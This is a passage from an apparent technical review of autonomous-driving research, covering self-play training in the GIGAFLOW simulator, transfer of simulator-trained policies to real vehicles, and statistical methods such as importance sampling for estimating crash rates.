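In *self-play*, copies of the policy drive all the cars and respond to one another, unlike the fixed-path opponents in CAT, AlignADV and ADV-0. No copy earns anything by causing a crash, so dangerous situations have to come about by themselves, as most do on real roads. (The Stanford study's fictitious self-play, despite its name, still trained a protagonist against an adversary.)

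In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used self-play on a very large scale to train a driving policy in their simulator GIGAFLOW, without human driving data or scripted scenarios.

### One policy in every car

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users travelling to random destinations. It builds these worlds from eight CARLA maps, which it stretches and mirrors into 128 variants. A single neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the nearby road layout and the positions, speeds and sizes of nearby road users, but not their destinations.

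The copies behave differently because the simulator gives each one its own randomly drawn settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 to 7 metres |
| Width | 0.8 to 3 metres |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times normal |
| Top speed | 13 to 30 metres per second |
| Preferred position in the lane | up to 0.5 metres off centre |
| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 point |
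| Fixed part of the crash penalty | 0 to 3 points |

A crash subtracts the fixed part plus 0.1 points for every metre per second, and reaching a destination earns 1 point. At 10 metres per second, the most reckless driver loses 1 point in a crash and the most cautious loses 4. The reckless driver will therefore try gaps that the cautious one avoids. Each copy knows its own settings but not the others', so it has to be ready for both kinds of driver. After training, an engineer can select the cautious style by changing the settings, without retraining the network.

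### Where the dangerous moments come from

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, so an event that happens once per year of driving would occur about 9,500 times. The later studies of adversarial traffic use a million training steps of a tenth of a second each, which amount to 28 hours of driving and a 0.3% chance of including such an event.

Volume alone might not be enough, because the traffic improves along with the policy. Better traffic creates harder interactions, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum, but better drivers also cause fewer emergencies. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a later attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results, shows that the reckless drivers help to keep emergencies occurring. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a driver whose crash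 penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range, though only about 19% of random pairs would include such a driver.

GIGAFLOW also deliberately includes faulty drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy learns only from the experience of the other drivers, who have to cope with the faulty ones. The faulty drivers aren't adversaries, because they don't target anyone's weaknesses, but they do mean that some of the danger is built in. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested removing noise, varied dynamics and varied rewards, but not removing the faulty drivers, so it is unclear how much those drivers contribute.

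Most of the simulated driving is still uneventful, so the training algorithm discards about 80% of it. It estimates each step's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the chosen action turned out than the value network predicted, and drops steps whose advantage is close to zero. Unlike the standard CVaR method, this filter also keeps actions that turned out much better than predicted. The filtering more than doubled training speed and produced a better final policy.

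Self-play also puts cars into awkward positions that recordings of competent drivers rarely contain. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with a car that starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while the same model trained by imitation drifts off the road.

### Cost and benchmark results

A run takes just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres, a run costs at most about $8,000, not counting development.

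Some skills took billions of training steps to learn. In one test, several motorway lanes narrow to one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably. The full training run has a trillion steps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on several benchmarks without further training:

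| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier result they list |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The self-play policy's lead on nuPlan is small. Waymax has no official overall score, so the researchers devised their own, but the collision rate used in it is clearly better, at 0.43% compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by imitation. In CARLA, the policy and its strongest rivals received the exact positions of other road users, so those scores don't reflect the difficulty of recognising them with cameras.

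### What 17.5 years without an incident means

The paper's most striking figure is an average of over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident is any collision or departure from the road, however minor. These figures imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres per hour.

The researchers made the simulated world easier for this test than in training. They gave all 50 drivers in each world the cautious settings, removed the noise from the cars' motion and used ordinary traffic lights. They also made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were, and let it make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The simulated count is stricter because it includes minor contacts,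 but the simulated cars shared the road only with cautious copies of themselves, unlike human drivers.

The paper doesn't say who was at fault in these incidents. It does assign fault for collisions in two of the benchmarks, based on the researchers' own review:

- In nuPlan, there were 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from sensor noise or invalid starting positions, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights.
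- In Waymax, there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. About 104 came from unavoidable behaviour by the benchmark's own cars, and 78 from scenes that began with a collision. The policy was at fault in five.

The recorded human drives in Waymax support this reading. They register a collision in 0.61% of scenes, more than the policy does, but few of those drivers can really have crashed, so many of these collisions are probably errors in the data. The researchers also published videos of all the infractions so that others can check their judgement. In CARLA, they attribute 69% of infractions to specific problems with the benchmark, such as gridlock and pedestrians who dart into the road.

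### Habits that human drivers don't share

A driving policy trained only with copies of itself can learn conventions that work with those copies but fail with human drivers. For example, a car might pull out of a side road because, in training, traffic on the main road always braked for it.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the drivers, and they offer the benchmarks as evidence that it worked. They write in their summary that the policy drove "amidst human drivers". But in both nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts speed to keep a safe gap. The Waymax vehicles took paths recorded from human drivers, but the formula set their speed. The results therefore support only the weaker claim that the policy can drive among unfamiliar rule-following cars.

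A separate test measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings of human traffic. GIGAFLOW's traffic scored 0.62, the best learned model in the comparison 0.66 and recorded human driving 0.72. Vehicles that never moved scored 0.50, only 0.12 below GIGAFLOW. On speed alone, GIGAFLOW scored 0.26 and the human recordings 0.56.

More direct evidence comes from Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu, who trained a policy on a map of their own city. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. Hiding the side road's yield line changed the outcome in only one scene, so the cars were using something else to decide who went first. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle, met an oncoming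 car and stopped, and then neither car made room for the other.

The Tartu policy scored 29 on the CARLA routes where Apple's scored 93. It was about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 years of simulated driving rather than 9,500, so GIGAFLOW may not share its failures. Its reward also did not cover giving way at these lines. Apple's policy committed almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA, which suggests it had learned at least some of the rules.

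A small amount of human driving can correct some of these habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then ran self-play with an extra penalty whenever the policy gave a low probability to actions that the imitator considered likely. These are the results when the policy drives among replayed human traffic:

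| | Plain self-play | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions where the policy was at fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The policy caused a third as many collisions but left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The trade is worthwhile if the collisions avoided are worse than the additional road departures. The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%.

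Plain self-play in this experiment used a very simple reward and no variation in driving style, so the 2.1% figure is not an estimate for GIGAFLOW. The replayed cars also can't respond to the policy. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same problem by using a large model of human driving as the reference.

### Waiting for trouble or looking for it

Self-play relies on dangerous events arising often enough in ordinary traffic, while adversarial training uses extra computation to find them sooner. At the speed and success rate reported for CAT, its search finds one crash about every 4.8 seconds. GIGAFLOW's self-play simulates about 9,000 kilometres of driving in that time. Ignoring hardware differences, it therefore produces crashes faster than CAT if its cars crash more than once every 9,000 kilometres.

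Early in training, and with reckless drivers on the road, they probably do. But cautious copies of the finished policy go 3 million kilometres between incidents, and an adversary with CAT's success rate would find crashes more than 300 times as fast. Its success rate against such a good driver would presumably be much lower, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no test in which an adversary trained against their finished policy. Such a test could reveal weaknesses that cautious traffic never exposes.

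The adversary's crashes may be less useful for training, since some are unrealistic and others, as Mei and colleagues found, are unavoidable. In self-play, other drivers have their own destinations and usually lose points in a crash too, so they have a reason to help avoid it. The traffic can still be unrealistic, as a few of GIGAFLOW's drivers are willing to drive against the flow. A car may also be unable to avoid a crash when a driver who can't see it runs into it from behind.

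As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare self-play with training against a crash-seeking adversary on equal terms. Researchers have compared self-play with other kinds of training. *DriveZero* (2026) used the same simulator to train one policy that drives a single car and another that also drives up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The second policy, trained by self-play, had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

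Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies did best in the kind of traffic they had trained with. Policies trained directly against replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of test scenes with replayed traffic, fewer than the self-play policy with human data. When copies of these policies drove together, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%, compared with about 0.2% for copies of the self-play policy.

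The design of *CounterPlay* (2026) would suit the missing comparison. Every method in it starts from the same self-play policy and has the same budget for further training. One method continues ordinary self-play, another restarts drives from shortly before a failure, and a third uses earlier versions of the policy to control some of the other cars. A fair test of an adversary would also have to count the adversary's search toward that budget, and test the finished policies both against new attacks and in traffic that neither method had used.

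The two approaches can also be combined. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mentions a form of self-play in which a teacher policy learns to create situations that are difficult for a student, as an adversary would, but still solvable.

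## Moving a simulator-trained driver into a full-size vehicle

Much robust training rests on the argument that the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the real vehicle and road, can be treated as one more disturbance, d. Let D be the set of disturbances a policy meets in training, and suppose its return stays above some level R under every one of them. If d belongs to D, the policy's return on the road is also above R.

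The argument is valid, but both premises are hard to meet. A policy that has beaten one adversary hasn't faced everything in D, as Vinitsky and colleagues showed by swapping adversaries between training runs. The second premise may also fail, because d may lie outside D.

### Does the real world lie inside the training set?

On the Stanford group's test car, slow steering alone could produce errors larger than any their adversary could cause. A powered wheelchair provides a second example. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, drove one through several manoeuvres and then adjusted their simulator until the simulated wheelchair followed the same paths. Some settings ended up far from the first guess:

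| Simulator setting | First guess | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways damping, rear wheels (per second) | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| Sideways damping, front wheels (per second) | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Centre of mass, distance behind the reference point | 0 cm | 27 cm |
| Air drag coefficient | 0.2 | 1.13 |

Varying the rear damping from a tenth of the first guess to ten times that guess would still have missed the fitted value by a factor of 3.5. The fit also reduced the typical distance between the simulated and real paths from 85 to 11 centimetres in a figure of eight, a manoeuvre it hadn't used.

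Amano and Azumi warn that these values correct the simulator as a whole and aren't physical measurements. For example, at 1 metre per second, even the fitted drag coefficient produces less than 1 newton of drag, so the fitting procedure could have chosen almost any value. The wheelchair result therefore shows that a guessed range can miss the setting a simulator needs, but it doesn't show how much the real physics differs from the guess.

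Other differences don't fit into D. *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2018) describes how a slight mismatch in road geometry can make the software register a vehicle on the wrong stretch of road, an error that an adversary pushing on the car never causes.

Engineers can enlarge D, but a policy trained for ice on every drive learns to go slowly. They can also reduce d by converting what the real vehicle senses and does into the form used in training.

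### From CARLA to a Ford van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison took the second route in *Sim2Real-AD*. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied merging from a slip road.) They trained a policy in CARLA and ran it on a full-size electric Ford E-Transit van without any training on real driving (*zero-shot transfer*).

The policy, DriveVLM-RL, comes from earlier work by the same group. During training, a vision-language model, which relates images to text, helps to set the reward by lowering it when the scene matches a description such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. In the road trials, the model had no influence on the driving and ran only so that the researchers could see what reward it would have given. The policy is a small network that needs 2 milliseconds per decision. A vision-language model took 580 milliseconds in a test on the same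 hardware, long enough for the van to travel 2.4 metres at 15 kilometres per hour.

#### One camera in place of a perfect map

In CARLA, the policy receives an overhead map of its surroundings, with 192 by 192 cells covering an area 20 metres square. Its 14 layers mark which cells contain road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and so on. The simulator fills in the map perfectly, even behind the car and behind obstacles, which no sensor on a real vehicle can do. The van has seven cameras, three lidars and a radar, but the policy uses only one forward-facing camera.

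The *geometric observation bridge* builds the map from that camera in two steps. A standard image network first labels every pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The software then projects the labels onto the ground, which it assumes to be flat. For a level camera at height h, a ground point that appears at an angle θ below the horizon lies at a distance of

distance = h / tan θ

The van's camera is 1.7 metres above the ground, so a point on the road 5 metres away appears 18.8 degrees below the horizon and one 20 metres away appears 4.9 degrees below it. Small errors in the camera's angle affect distance estimates more for far points than for near ones. If the van's nose dips by one degree under braking, the nearer point seems to be 5.3 metres away and the farther one 25 metres, so obstacles look farther away than they are while the van is braking for them.

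Huang and colleagues compared the camera-based maps with perfect ones on 200 CARLA images. The camera-based maps mark 51% of the cells as road, compared with a true figure of 31%. They find 79% of the road in the camera's view, but only 42% of what they label as road is road. Their layers for vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights overlap the true ones by less than 1%, so an object may appear in roughly the right place but almost never in the right cells.

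On recorded footage from the van, the road layer overlapped by an average of 94% from one image to the next. This consistency helps prevent jerky driving, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a map that was always wrong in the same way would score 100%.

#### The same command, a wider turn

The van also responds differently to commands. CARLA policies usually output a steering command as a fraction of the maximum angle, and its effect depends on that maximum and on the wheelbase (the distance between the axles):

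| | CARLA car | E-Transit van |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase | 2.875 m | 3.67 m |
| Maximum steering angle | 70° | 38.5° |
| Turning radius at a 10% command | 23 m | 55 m |
| Command needed for a 23-metre radius | 10% | 23% |

A policy that sent its CARLA commands straight to the van would run wide in every bend. In the *physics-aware action mapping*, the policy instead outputs a desired speed and a desired curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. The vehicle's own software converts the curvature into a steering angle,

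steering angle = arctan(wheelbase × κ)

and a conventional feedback controller adjusts throttle and brake to reach the desired speed. Moving the policy to another vehicle requires new values for the wheelbase, the maximum angle and three controller settings, but no retraining. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes. Someone also had to drive each route once to record waypoints for the policy to follow.

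Even with the mapping, the van can't make every turn the policy requests. At full scale, the policy can request a turning radius of about 1 metre, but the van's minimum is 4.6 metres. The steering formula also ignores delay and assumes that the tyres roll without slipping. These simplifications don't matter much at walking pace on a gentle bend, but at higher speeds or on a wet road, the van would drift from the requested curve, and the policy would have to correct it using the next camera images.

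### Training in two phases

Huang and colleagues first tried to introduce the new maps and the new commands together, but training was unstable, so they split training into two phases. In the first, the policy trains for a million steps with the new commands and CARLA's perfect maps. In the second, it trains for another 500,000 steps with maps built from CARLA's simulated camera.

The second phase exposes the policy to errors in the camera-based maps before the policy is moved to the van. The simulator runs the actual conversion software, so training includes one large part of d without anyone having to guess the size of the error. The remaining gap is the difference between simulated and real camera images.

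### A bound with three error terms

A theorem in the paper limits how much worse the policy can do on the van than in simulation:

real return ≥ simulated return − C₁·ε₁ − C₂·ε₂ − C₃·δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε₁ is the average error in the maps, and ε₂ is the largest difference between the curvature the policy requests and the curvature the van drives. δ measures how much the maps in the second training phase differ statistically from those on the road. It is 0 if the two kinds of map are indistinguishable and 1 if they never look alike. The constants depend on the reward, the policy and the speed. This means reality no longer has to lie inside the training set, only close to it.

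The second term shows why speed matters. A steady curvature error moves the vehicle sideways by up to

½ × speed² × time² × ε₂

Suppose ε₂ is 0.01 per metre, so the van follows a circle of 100 metres radius when it should go straight. At 15 kilometres per hour, it is 9 centimetres off after one second and 78 after three. At 50 kilometres per hour, it is 96 centimetres off after one second. (The policy would normally correct the error before then.)

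The third term makes the guarantee too weak to use. C₃ is twice the largest possible reward per step and γ is 0.98, so the term equals 5,000δ times that reward. The best and worst possible returns differ by only about 100 times that reward, so the theorem rules out no outcome once δ exceeds 0.02. At δ = 0.02, an ideal observer who saw a single map could correctly tell whether it came from CARLA or Madison only 51% of the time. Real and simulated camera maps are unlikely to be that similar.

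The theorem also assumes that the reward changes gradually with the vehicle's position, but a crash penalty changes abruptly, since one centimetre can separate a near miss from a collision. The proof also adds up the map errors as if a wrong command affected only the immediate reward, when it also changes where the van will be afterwards. The three terms are a helpful list of what can go wrong, but they don't guarantee that the van is safe.

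### What the conversion costs in simulation

Huang and colleagues tested the steps separately in CARLA, on ten routes in the town where the policy had trained:

| Set-up | Success rate | Collisions per route | Distance per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original commands, perfect maps | 57% | 0.20 | 187 m |
| New commands, perfect maps | 37% | 0.30 | 118 m |
| New commands, camera maps, two-phase training | 27% | 0.30 | 100 m |
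| Original policy given camera maps without retraining | 20% | 0.20 | 84 m |

The complete system loses more than half of the original success rate. Two thirds of that loss comes from the new commands, and Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the speed controller's lag and to imprecise steering in tight bends. The complete system succeeded in 8 of 30 drives. The unadapted policy's 20% success rate would be 6 of 30, so chance could easily explain the gap. Of the complete system's 22 failures, 9 were for collisions and 13 were for running red lights.

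Every row in the table uses CARLA's own car, so the results reflect the drawbacks of the new commands but not their benefit. That benefit appears only on a vehicle with a different wheelbase and steering range, and could have been measured by simulating a vehicle with the van's dimensions.

Neither the original policy nor the converted one had learned to drive outside the one town it trained in, and both succeeded in at most 10% of drives in four other CARLA towns. Huang and colleagues treat the gap between familiar and unfamiliar roads and traffic as a separate problem, which their method doesn't address.

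### Sixty drives per policy in Madison

The road trials took place on a single day, 23 December 2025, on two streets in Madison. A safety driver sat in the van. A safety layer limited the speed to 15 kilometres per hour, and actual speeds were mostly between 4 and 11. Huang and colleagues also tested VLM-RL, a policy with a simpler language-based reward, using the same conversion software. Each policy made 20 drives per scenario:

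| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car whose speed varies | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Passing a parked car and traffic cones | 16 (80%) | 5 (25%) |
| Stop sign, with a pedestrian at the crossing | 15 (75%) | 2 (10%) |

A drive counted as a success if the van finished the task in reasonable time without intervention. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's drives and 16 of VLM-RL's.

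The success rates on the road are much higher than the 27% in simulation because the tasks were much easier. The simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, while each road scenario contained one known difficulty on a straight or slightly curved street. The sample is also small, so with 15 successes in 20 drives, the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

It is harder to tell how much of the caution came from the policy. Before the trials, Huang and colleagues replayed recorded camera images to it. Its speed command fell from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h when a pedestrian appeared, and from 32.9 to 32.2 km/h for the parked car. These speeds are all above the 15 km/h limit, so neither reduction would have slowed the van. The researchers note that a replay only approximates live driving. In the paper's pseudocode, the safety layer also brakes fully whenever an obstacle comes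 within a set distance, and the trial results don't separate those stops from the policy's own. Both policies had the same safety layer, so it can't explain the difference in their success rates, though it may have raised both.

Huang and colleagues call the trials a proof of concept and acknowledge that they used one vehicle at one site on one day. They list three limits to overcome: the low speed, the recorded route, and the single camera, which captures too little in sharp turns and at wide junctions.

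### A real car that follows a virtual one

The van's policy still has to cope with how the van moves, because it receives the van's real speed and surroundings at every step. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich removed this requirement too in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their policy drove a virtual car on the onboard computer while the real car followed the virtual one.

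They first trained a policy to follow random paths in a simple two-dimensional simulator. A second network learned to imitate this policy and to predict its next four seconds of acceleration and steering, in steps of 0.1 seconds. On the road, the virtual car starts from the real car's position and then moves exactly as in training. A conventional path-following controller steers the real car along the virtual car's path. Its acceleration is

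real acceleration = virtual acceleration + 1.5 × distance behind + 1.0 × speed shortfall

where both errors refer to the virtual car's position and speed one step earlier. If the real car is 20 centimetres behind that point and 0.1 metres per second too slow, it accelerates by an extra 0.4 metres per second squared. If it falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step. If it overtakes, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

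Steinecker and colleagues tested this on a 1.9-kilometre route at a closed test site, at up to 11 metres per second (40 kilometres per hour). The real car was on average 2.9 centimetres from the virtual path, and never more than 18.5 centimetres. Its position along the path was off by 6.8 centimetres on average and by at most 50 centimetres, at the start of the drive.

These figures measure how well one car followed the other. Steinecker and colleagues deliberately did not evaluate whether the policy drove well, and the tests involved no obstacles or traffic. In their conclusion, they claim robustness to changes in tyres, friction and weather, but they tested on only one paved route.

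The design is weak on low-friction roads, where the real car may not be able to brake as hard as the virtual one. The virtual car is allowed to brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, which stops it from 11 metres per second in about 30 metres. If ice limits the real car to 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 60 metres and slides 30 metres past the virtual car. Letting the virtual car skip ahead doesn't help once it has stopped. Steinecker and colleagues accept that their method may fail under a severe mismatch such as drifting, and suggest resetting the virtual car to the real car's position when the two separate sideways.

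With this design, the policy would also rarely need robust training against forces or altered friction, because the car it controls always behaves as it did in the simulator. The feedback controller handles those disturbances, within the limits of the tyres' grip.

### Earlier attempts to cross the gap

*Virtual to Real Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Pan, You and colleagues, 2017) addressed the visual side of the problem two years before the Berkeley racing experiment, which had the same first author. The method converted TORCS images into realistic ones during training. One network divided each game image into labelled regions, such as road, trees and vehicles, and a second turned those regions into something like a photograph. The policy learned to drive in TORCS but saw only the converted images.

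The policy was then shown about 15,000 frames of real driving video, and its choice of left, right or straight ahead was compared with the human driver's. It agreed in 43.4% of frames. The same learner trained on unconverted TORCS images agreed in 28.3%, and a network trained directly on labelled real video agreed in 53.6%. Random guessing among three options gives 33%, so the conversion raised the policy from slightly below chance to 10 points above it. The policy never controlled a car in this test, and each frame came from the human's route, so a wrong answer never put it in a worse position. The claim that the method could produce a vehicle ready for the real world goes well beyond this test.

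*Domain randomisation* follows the same reasoning as training against an adversary's disturbances, but the simulator draws properties such as lighting, friction or mass at random for each drive. Engineers hope that the real world will then look to the driver like one more variation. An adversary searches the permitted range for the worst case, while randomisation covers the range more evenly. In both methods, an engineer has to choose the range.

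Pan and colleagues' image conversion did better on a new track than a policy trained on ten TORCS tracks. But the conversion networks had trained on images from the new track, so it wasn't entirely new to their system. In the wheelchair study, Amano and Azumi combined randomisation with their fitted simulator, varying brightness between 0.8 and 1.3 times normal and moving the obstacle by up to a metre. The policy then steered the real wheelchair around a cardboard box in a corridor, at up to 0.3 metres per second, without further training.

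Full-size cars have run learned policies since at least 2019. Steinecker and colleagues describe a low-speed test from that year in which a network controlled acceleration and steering directly, and another in which a car learned lane following on the road, without a simulator. A 2020 project focused on the camera images, and its policy only steered, at constant speed. In 2023, researchers used a detailed "digital twin", a simulator built to match one particular car. This reduces the difference between the simulator and the car, but it takes a lot of engineering, and the match may not last when the load or the road surface changes.

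### Does robustness from an adversary carry over?

The van and the Munich car show that a driving policy can transfer from a simulator to a full-size vehicle. Neither policy was trained against an adversary or with a risk-averse objective, so these tests can't show whether robustness gained from such training also transfers. RACER used a risk-averse objective on a real vehicle, but it learned directly on that vehicle, a small car, so it didn't test transfer from a simulator.

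*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained policies on physical vehicles in a 1:25 scale model city. Two groups of cars enter a roundabout from different sides, and the policy sets the acceleration of the first car in each group. The other cars follow a standard formula for human driving. A motion-capture system tracks every car, so the observation gap is much smaller than the van's.

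In the simulator, a zero-sum adversary altered the policy's commands, its readings or both. Other policies trained with random noise or without disturbances. All of them then ran in the model city without further training:

| Training | Trials | Average travel time | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned policy | 47 | 23.6 s | 0 |
| No disturbances | 32 | 22.8 s | 0 |
| Random noise, commands | 37 | 23.1 s | 0 |
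| Random noise, readings | 18 | 23.0 s | 0 |
| Random noise, both | 26 | 25.8 s | 0 |
| Adversary, commands | 23 | 22.1 s | 0 |
| Adversary, readings | 26 | 21.4 s | 10 |
| Adversary, both | 29 | 22.1 s | 0 |

The three policies trained against an adversary were the fastest, beating the one trained without disturbances by 0.7 to 1.4 seconds. But the fastest one also caused every crash. Chalaki and colleagues report that it accelerated especially hard, which led to collisions between the two cars it controlled. The policy trained without disturbances never crashed, so adversarial training could not reduce crashes, and in one case it made driving much less safe.

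The reward probably explains this. It penalises delay, standing still, jerky driving and speeding, but not collisions. The adversary therefore earned its reward by slowing traffic down, and the policy became robust against delay by learning to keep moving when its readings were wrong. The Berkeley adversary, by contrast, trained with a reward that penalised crashes.

The difference between ten crashes and none is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials, but each kind of training produced only one policy, and another training run might have turned out differently. Tests on model cars are also weak evidence of how tyres, weight transfer or camera errors would affect a full-size vehicle.

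The Madison trials offer a good template for a full-size test. Huang and colleagues ran two policies through identical conversion software on the same streets, so any difference between them came from training. Comparing an ordinary policy with an adversarially trained one in the same way, with both trained in the same simulator and with the same reward, would isolate the adversary's effect. The vehicle would also need to behave differently from the simulated one in ways the software doesn't already correct, for example because of a heavy load or a wet road. Otherwise both policies would be driving in almost the same conditions they trained in, and any added robustness would be hard to detect.

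## What simulated crashes say about real roads

Transferring a safety claim from the simulator to the road is harder than transferring a driving policy like the Madison van's, because a crash rate depends on both how the car handles each danger and how often that danger occurs.

A simulated crash rate can be wrong for real roads even if the policy handles cut-ins equally well in both, because the rate also depends on how often drivers cut in. Suppose a policy crashes in one of every 100 cut-ins, both in simulation and on the road. If drivers cut in once every 10,000 miles in simulation but once every 1,000 miles on the road, the policy has one such crash per million miles in simulation and ten per million on the road.

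### 275 million miles without a death

The direct way to avoid this problem is to drive on real roads and count crashes. RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how long that would take. Its benchmark was the 2013 US death rate for human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a car causes p deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

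If a self-driving car had the same death rate p as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death would fall to 5% when n reached 3.0/p, or 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

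That only shows the car is no worse. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better car about 44, a difference only just too large to attribute to chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* argues that this estimate, like similar ones from Volvo and Mobileye, relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters most for fleets with a handful of fatal crashes. It doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, because that calculation uses the binomial distribution.

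Claims about milder events need much less driving to support them. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would support the same kind of claim about injuries. But a developer that changes its software every few weeks may not drive even that far with one version. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a changed vehicle may have to restart its test from zero.

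### Counting a crash as a hundredth of a crash

Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan use adversarial traffic to shorten the test. Their method gives a usable crash rate, which the Berkeley adversary's crashes did not. It uses *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then gives them a smaller weight, as CeSoR does in training.

Suppose another driver cuts in on one drive in 10,000, and one cut-in in five ends in a crash. At those rates, 100,000 simulated drives contain about ten cut-ins and two crashes. If the simulation makes cut-ins 100 times as likely, the same number of drives contains about 1,000 cut-ins and 200 crashes. Each crash then counts as one hundredth of a crash to correct for the extra cut-ins, so the estimate is still two crashes per 100,000 drives. The estimate is much more precise because chance typically moves a count of 200 by about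 7%, compared with about 70% for a count of two.

*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) gives the general formula:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum over n tests of P(crash | x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the natural probability of scenario x, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The weight is the ratio p(x)/q(x), which is 1/100 in the example. If the test changes the probabilities of two independent events in the same drive, their weights multiply, so two cut-ins would give a weight of 1/10,000.

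Simulated crash percentages can be converted into a crash rate in natural driving only if every scenario that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. CAT, the method that rewrites recorded traffic, always picks the highest-scoring path, so its percentages can't be converted.

### Choosing which car should misbehave

Feng and colleagues change the manoeuvres of at most one car at a time. If the test changed every manoeuvre of every car on a busy motorway, each drive's weight would be the product of hundreds of ratios, and a few drives with huge weights would dominate the estimate.

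They first build natural traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Once a second, each simulated car picks one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), with the frequencies that real drivers showed in similar positions. For each manoeuvre by each nearby car, the method then calculates

criticality = natural probability × probability that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the tested car

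The testers have to estimate the second factor with a stand-in driver model because they don't know how the tested car's software works. Only the surrounding car with the highest total criticality may depart from normal driving. It still drives normally with probability ε, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to that manoeuvre's criticality.

Here is a made-up case for a car directly ahead, with ε = 0.5:

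| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2.0 |
| Brake gently | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Brake hard | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.334 | 0.003 |

Hard braking becomes 334 times as likely, so a crash that follows it counts as 1/334. Uneventful moments become rarer and count double.

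The share ε protects against a poor stand-in model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the tested car can always cope with gentle braking. The car ahead will still brake gently at half the natural rate, and any resulting crash will have a weight of 2. The estimate remains correct on average but takes longer to settle. In the experiments, the method changed only about 1.7% of the manoeuvres near one tested car and 1.5% near the other.

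### How much faster the test became

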